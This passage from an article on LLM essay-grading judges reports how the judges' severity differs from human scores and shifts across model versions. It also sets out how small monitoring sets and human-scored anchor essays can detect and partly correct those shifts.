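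The Brazilian rubric gives up to 200 points for each of five skills, for a total of 1,000. Compared with the human scores, Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points too lenient on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too severe. The other ten judges were also too severe, by 23 to 148 points. The choice of judge could therefore change an essay's score by 219 points, more than a fifth of the total.

A developer who looked only at correlations would have missed this, because all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56.

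The human scores came from essay-correction websites, which give one result per essay and no details of who marked it. This makes them an imperfect standard for deciding whether any one judge is too severe, but the spread between judges does not depend on them. The English essays had two trained human raters each, whose average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most severe and most lenient judge was 15 to 33%. Because 11 judges will usually have a wider range than two raters, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times larger for the judges.

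This seems to contradict Asgari and colleagues, who found that the choice of judge hardly mattered. But their main rubrics consisted of specific yes/no checks, whereas the Brazilian rubric has six score levels for each skill, which leaves the judge more thresholds to set. Asgari and colleagues' judges also differed widely on a five-point scale, and all of them came from one model family.

Repeating the scoring made the results more consistent but did not remove the errors. Nine of the judges met the usual standard for consistency with a single score, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge differed more from a trained rater than the two trained raters differed from each other. Averaging many scores from a judge that is 189 points too severe makes the result more precise, but it remains about 189 points too low.

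### New versions of a judge

Severity can also change when a provider replaces an LLM with a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. Positive numbers mean the newer model gave higher scores.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
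| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would plausibly produce. They went in different directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a developer can't predict the next one. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years could see its average fall by 133 points even if the students wrote just as well. This differs from drift in human raters because the standard changed when one model replaced another, not while a single judge was marking.

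Agreement with people also changed in four of the five comparisons, sometimes for the better, though Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change. A developer who tracked agreement could therefore notice some new versions, but would not learn whether scores had gone up or down, or by how much.

A small monitoring set is more informative. The developer keeps a fixed set of essays, has both versions score them, and tests whether the average difference is too large to be chance:

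t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √m)

Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points. If m, the number of essays, is 20, the standard error is about 11 points, so a change of 71 points stands out clearly but a change of 19 does not. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points, which is small enough to detect the 19-point change.

In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, between the two Opus models, took about 100. False alarms occurred in 4 to 6% of tests. The monitor needs no human scores because both versions grade the same essays. It checks whether the standard has changed between versions, but not whether either version applies the users' standard.

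The monitor can also miss a change in criteria that raises as many scores as it lowers. Separate scores for each criterion would help too, especially if the judge gives each one in its own call. Using separate calls roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's test.

A developer should save the old scores because the old model version may become unavailable. The provider blocked Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only 11 judges scored the English essays. Where the provider allows it, freezing the model version prevents unexpected changes until the provider retires that version.

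### What anchor essays can correct

Matching the judge to its users requires human scores. In the simplest correction, people score a sample of essays (the anchors), and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on them from its later scores. If Nova Lite scores the anchors 148 points too low on average, an essay it scores at 480 is corrected to 628.

Sunkavalli tested several corrections on essays outside the anchor sample. He added these tests after registering his main predictions, so they are exploratory. The table gives the root-mean-square error, averaged over the judges.

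| Correction | Anchors | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average error | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average error | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average error | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

A short calculation explains why more anchors soon stop helping. Let s be the typical error that remains when the judge's average error is known exactly. With n anchors, the estimate of that average is itself wrong by about s/√n, so the total error is:

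total error ≈ s × √(1 + 1/n)

If s is 159, the formula gives 167, 162 and 160 for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, which matches Sunkavalli's results. Adding anchors cannot bring the error below s, because s comes from the judge's disagreements with people about particular essays, not from its overall severity.

The correction is most useful for averages and pass marks. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had passing human scores but failed under Nova Lite. Subtracting Nova Lite's average error, estimated from 100 anchors, reduced this share to 10%. But the share of essays that passed despite failing human scores rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of the results were still wrong. Correcting each Sonnet version with 100 anchors removed the false 133-point decline on average, and the remaining error was within about 13 points in 95% of simulations.

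The corrected scores contain little information about individual essays. Sunkavalli equates 133 points with 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, so one standard deviation is about 180 points. Giving every essay the average human score would therefore produce a typical error of about 180 points. The corrected judges' errors were only slightly smaller than this, and the uncorrected judges' errors were larger.

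*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges with workers' ratings. Recalibration almost eliminated the judges' average error, but a constant that ignored the judge matched the overall share of acceptable ratings nearly as well, so removing the average error does not show that a judge can tell good items from bad. Correcting the average also left a typical error of 10.7 percentage points in the share of acceptable items, whereas calibrating that share directly reduced the overall error to 0.1 points or less.

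A constant correction also assumes that the judge is equally severe at every level of quality. On two of Sunkavalli's four English essay sets, the judges were more severe towards good essays than towards weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Where judges are more severe towards good essays, adding the same number to every score still leaves the best essays scored too low and the weakest too high.

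### How many anchors are enough

Sunkavalli recommends 30 to 100 anchors, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found rescaling unreliable with fewer than roughly 40. Part of the difference probably comes from what they measured. Sunkavalli measured how many points the scores were off, an error that subtracting a constant can reduce even with ten anchors. Mukherjee and colleagues mainly report correlations, which subtracting a constant cannot improve.

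The initial correlation between the judge's scores and people's probably matters too. It was about 0.5 for Sunkavalli's judges but averaged only about 0.09 on Mukherjee and colleagues' health questions. With 40 anchors, chance alone can easily move an estimated correlation by 0.16. If the true correlation is 0.09, the estimate will therefore be negative in more than a quarter of samples, and a line fitted to such a sample would reverse the judge's ranking. This would almost never happen at a true correlation of 0.5.

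More flexible corrections need more anchors because they estimate more than a single average. With 100 anchors, Sunkavalli's attempt to match the whole distribution did worse than subtracting a constant. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a straight-line correction reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well as a neural network when both had 100 anchors. With 1,500 labels, the network did better, with an average error of 0.320 against 0.359 for the straight line. It could fit a curved relation between judge and human scores.

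A developer with 30 anchors can therefore correct a judge's general severity, but should not try to reshape its scale. If there is a pass mark, 30 anchors may be too few even to correct severity. Given Sunkavalli's typical remaining error of 159 points, the estimated correction would be off by about 29 points with 30 anchors and 16 points with 100.

Anchors also have to match the current task. When Sunkavalli replaced the five skill scores with one overall score for the same Brazilian essays, some judges became much more severe and others more lenient. A correction calculated under one rubric may therefore be wrong under another. If the developer adds a criterion, she has to rescore the anchors herself under the new rubric before using them to correct the judge.
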